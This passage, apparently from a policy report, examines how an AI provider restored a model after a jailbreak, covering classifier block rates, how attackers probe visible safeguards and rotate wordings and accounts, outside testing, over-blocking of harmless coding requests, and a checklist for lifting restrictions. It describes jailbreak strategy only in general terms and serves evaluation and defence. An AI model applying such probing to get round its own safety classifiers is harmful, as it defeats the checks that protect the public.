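| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
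| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |

"Over 99%" could mean a result close to either column, and an attacker who can make 100 attempts would care a great deal which.

But real attempts are not independent. Suppose there are 100 ways to word the technique, and the classifier always blocks 99 of them and never blocks the other. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not 63.4%. An attacker who tries all 100 wordings is certain to succeed, and can then reuse the one that works or post it online.

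Attackers also learn from each fallback notice which wordings to abandon. A similar concern led Anthropic at first to hide Fable 5's safeguards against certain requests about developing advanced language models, because users can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes longer. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's later admission that hiding them was "the wrong tradeoff".

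Failed attempts also help the provider spot attackers. If its staff close an account after noticing 40 blocked requests from it, the attacker can't go on to make a hundredth request from that account.

The 99% figure covers only Amazon's technique, so it would stay the same even if a completely different jailbreak worked every time. The threat can also change quickly. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that by January 2026 an Anthropic defence had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. Testers still found narrower jailbreaks, and in February the UK's AISI developed a new attack method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. CNAS notes that closed models had until then been difficult to jailbreak because attackers couldn't see their internal parameters.

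### Having outsiders test it

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but it is the only source for this claim. Infosecurity Magazine attributed the claim to the company when it reported the model's return, and CAISI has apparently published no statement. Nobody outside the talks can tell how long the researchers tested the safeguards, how many attempts they made, or whether they tried variants of Amazon's technique.

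The verdict is also not evidence of how much the new classifier helped, because the researchers reportedly thought highly of the old safeguards too. It is better evidence that Fable 5 was hard to jailbreak in general than that Anthropic had fixed this particular problem.

CAISI was well placed to do the work quickly because it already had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development, as did AISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this access. CAISI is also part of the department that had imposed the order, so it had little obvious reason to favor Anthropic, although by late June both sides wanted to end the dispute.

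CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable and systematic safety assessments, according to *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for mandatory testing. The June executive order also divided responsibility for testing models among several agencies, including the National Security Agency and CISA, instead of giving CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A provider that satisfies CAISI may therefore still have to convince the other agencies.

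Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards when a new model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security. Pogorelec reported that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November. Testing the underlying model can show what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak, but testers need the version with its classifiers switched on to find out whether a jailbreak works.

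### Reopening in stages

Mythos 5 had begun to return to approved US organisations before Fable 5 came back through Anthropic's own apps and developer platform. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic didn't present this limit as a safety measure, and the limit would barely have slowed an attacker with several accounts.

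Within Anthropic's own products, Fable 5 therefore returned to everyone worldwide at once. The company could have started with a random 5% of users, which would have quickly shown how many harmless requests the new classifier blocked, because every large group of users includes programmers. It would have revealed less about security, since attackers are rare and might not have been in the group. Starting with vetted organisations keeps most attackers out, but vetted security teams don't make the same requests as the general public, so their false positive rate is a poor estimate of the public's.

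Wider access to Mythos took much longer. Mythos 5.1 was released in September only to a set of US organisations, according to Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post for a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents. In October, the expanded verification programme let infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws apply for its defensive tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

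Such delays can be harmful because the models find serious flaws. Anthropic's partners had confirmed at least 129,000 vulnerabilities by July, and the company's own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. CNA reports that more than 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated critical or high severity.

### Jailbreak reports after the return

The first public challenge came in early July, within days of the model's return. A developer claimed that people could bypass its safeguards fairly easily and use it to plan crimes, according to *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a report on the German technology site t3n. The claim is unverified. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in its mid-July tests, but the developer could have found a narrower one.

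In September Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, after its own tests and tests by two outside organisations it had hired. It described jailbreaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's severity scale, so this statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high or medium. Anthropic could provide more complete information by publishing the number and severity of the reports it receives through HackerOne.

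By then Anthropic had also begun to allow some of what the July classifier blocked. Amazon's researchers had needed special wording to make Fable 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Fable 5.1 lets any user ask for this openly. It still blocks requests for exploits, so the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report should remain blocked. The change supports Anthropic's view that most of Amazon's finding was minor, though Anthropic made both judgments itself.

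A provider should keep testing the original technique after a change like this, because an update meant to let more harmless requests through could also let the old jailbreak work again. The testers also need to update what they count as a failure of the safeguards. If they still counted every vulnerability found in source code, Fable 5.1 would look much weaker than Fable 5 only because Anthropic had changed what the safeguards allow.

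### Reducing false positives

When Anthropic announced the new classifier on 30 June, it gave no figure for the increase in false positives. It has since reported large reductions in cybersecurity blocks.

| Date | Change in cybersecurity blocks | Compared with | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, new Fable 5 classifier | More blocks, amount not given | Earlier Fable 5 safeguards | Routine coding and debugging |
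| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer per session | "Previous safeguards" on Fable 5 | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| November, Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer | Fable 5.1 | Early tests in Claude Code and two other Anthropic products |

If both reductions applied to the same work, a programmer who ran into 100 blocks with Fable 5 would run into about 16 with Fable 5.2. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products. It is also unclear whether the "previous safeguards" in the September comparison, as Kelly quotes it, were those of June or July. If they were July's, part of the improvement only reversed the increase in blocks that came with the fix.

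The fall in blocks doesn't measure the fall in false positives, because some of September's reduction presumably came from allowing searches of source code, which Anthropic had previously blocked on purpose. These percentages also don't show what share of harmless requests Fable 5.2 still blocks.

Anthropic examined false positives more directly for Fable 5.1. It sampled cybersecurity-related sessions with two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had another AI model pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

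Safeguards also affect results on ordinary technical work. Kelly reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Both use the same underlying model, so the gap of about five percentage points gives an idea of how much Fable's stricter safeguards still lower performance.

Anthropic has described how it narrows a classifier most fully for biology. When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked almost all biology requests. Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. They then checked that it still caught dangerous requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology requests fell by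 about 85%. Such a large reduction was probably easier because the original block was so broad. Rules that separate harmless requests from dangerous ones are harder to write for cybersecurity, where a programmer and an attacker may want the same code.

Providers also have a commercial reason to block less. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. When a provider reduces blocking, it should therefore also publish what its safeguards still catch. Fable 5.1's classifiers got top scores on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, but a slightly weaker classifier could too, so future versions will need harder tests.

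### A checklist for lifting a restriction

A provider doesn't need to pass every check before lifting a restriction imposed because of a minor jailbreak. For example, it can measure false positives after restoring access if weaker models give the same help. But the provider should have firm evidence on the fix, the outside test and the monitoring before it restores access after a jailbreak that produces working attacks on power equipment.

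| Check | Evidence to ask for | Fable 5 when it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fix stop the reported technique? | The block rate and the number of attempts | Over 99%, number of attempts not given |
| Does it stop variants? | Results on wordings and tasks kept out of training | None published |
| Is what still gets through harmless? | A comparison with weaker models | Anthropic said it was too vague to help an attacker |
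| Have outsiders tested the fix? | A report in the testers' own words, without the prompts | CAISI tested it, but Anthropic reported the result |
| How many more harmless requests does it block? | Block rates before and after, on the same sample | An increase, with no figure |
| Will somebody notice new attempts? | Staff on duty, stored traffic and a channel for reports | 30 days of stored traffic and a HackerOne programme, with a round-the-clock team being set up |
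| Can the makers of any flawed products protect their customers? | A patch or a temporary defence | Little left to do, because the flaws were already known or planted |
| Who can restrict access again, and on what grounds? | Written conditions | None published |

In June, Senator Warner asked for something like the last item when he told CyberScoop that export restrictions on models need "clear rules and consistent standards". Written conditions would also help customers, who could prepare for another interruption if they knew what might cause it.

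Some signs suggest that a provider or government lifted a restriction too early:

- Testers or attackers get the same dangerous help with small changes to the original prompt.
- Stored traffic shows that the technique worked for several accounts before anyone noticed.
- Attackers use the exposed vulnerability while operators are still waiting for a patch.
- The provider has to withdraw the model again because it can't block the new attempts separately.

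When checking whether the fix holds, the severity of reported jailbreaks matters more than a rise in their number. Fable 5 came back with a new reporting programme and a lot of publicity, so more people were probably looking for jailbreaks.

Other signs suggest that the restriction lasted too long:

- Testers have established that weaker models give the same help, but access stays closed.
- The fix has passed its tests, and nobody can name a further condition for reopening.
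- Attackers can already get the blocked ability from another model, while defenders still can't get it from an approved supplier.
- Defenders leave known flaws unrepaired because they are waiting for the model to come back.
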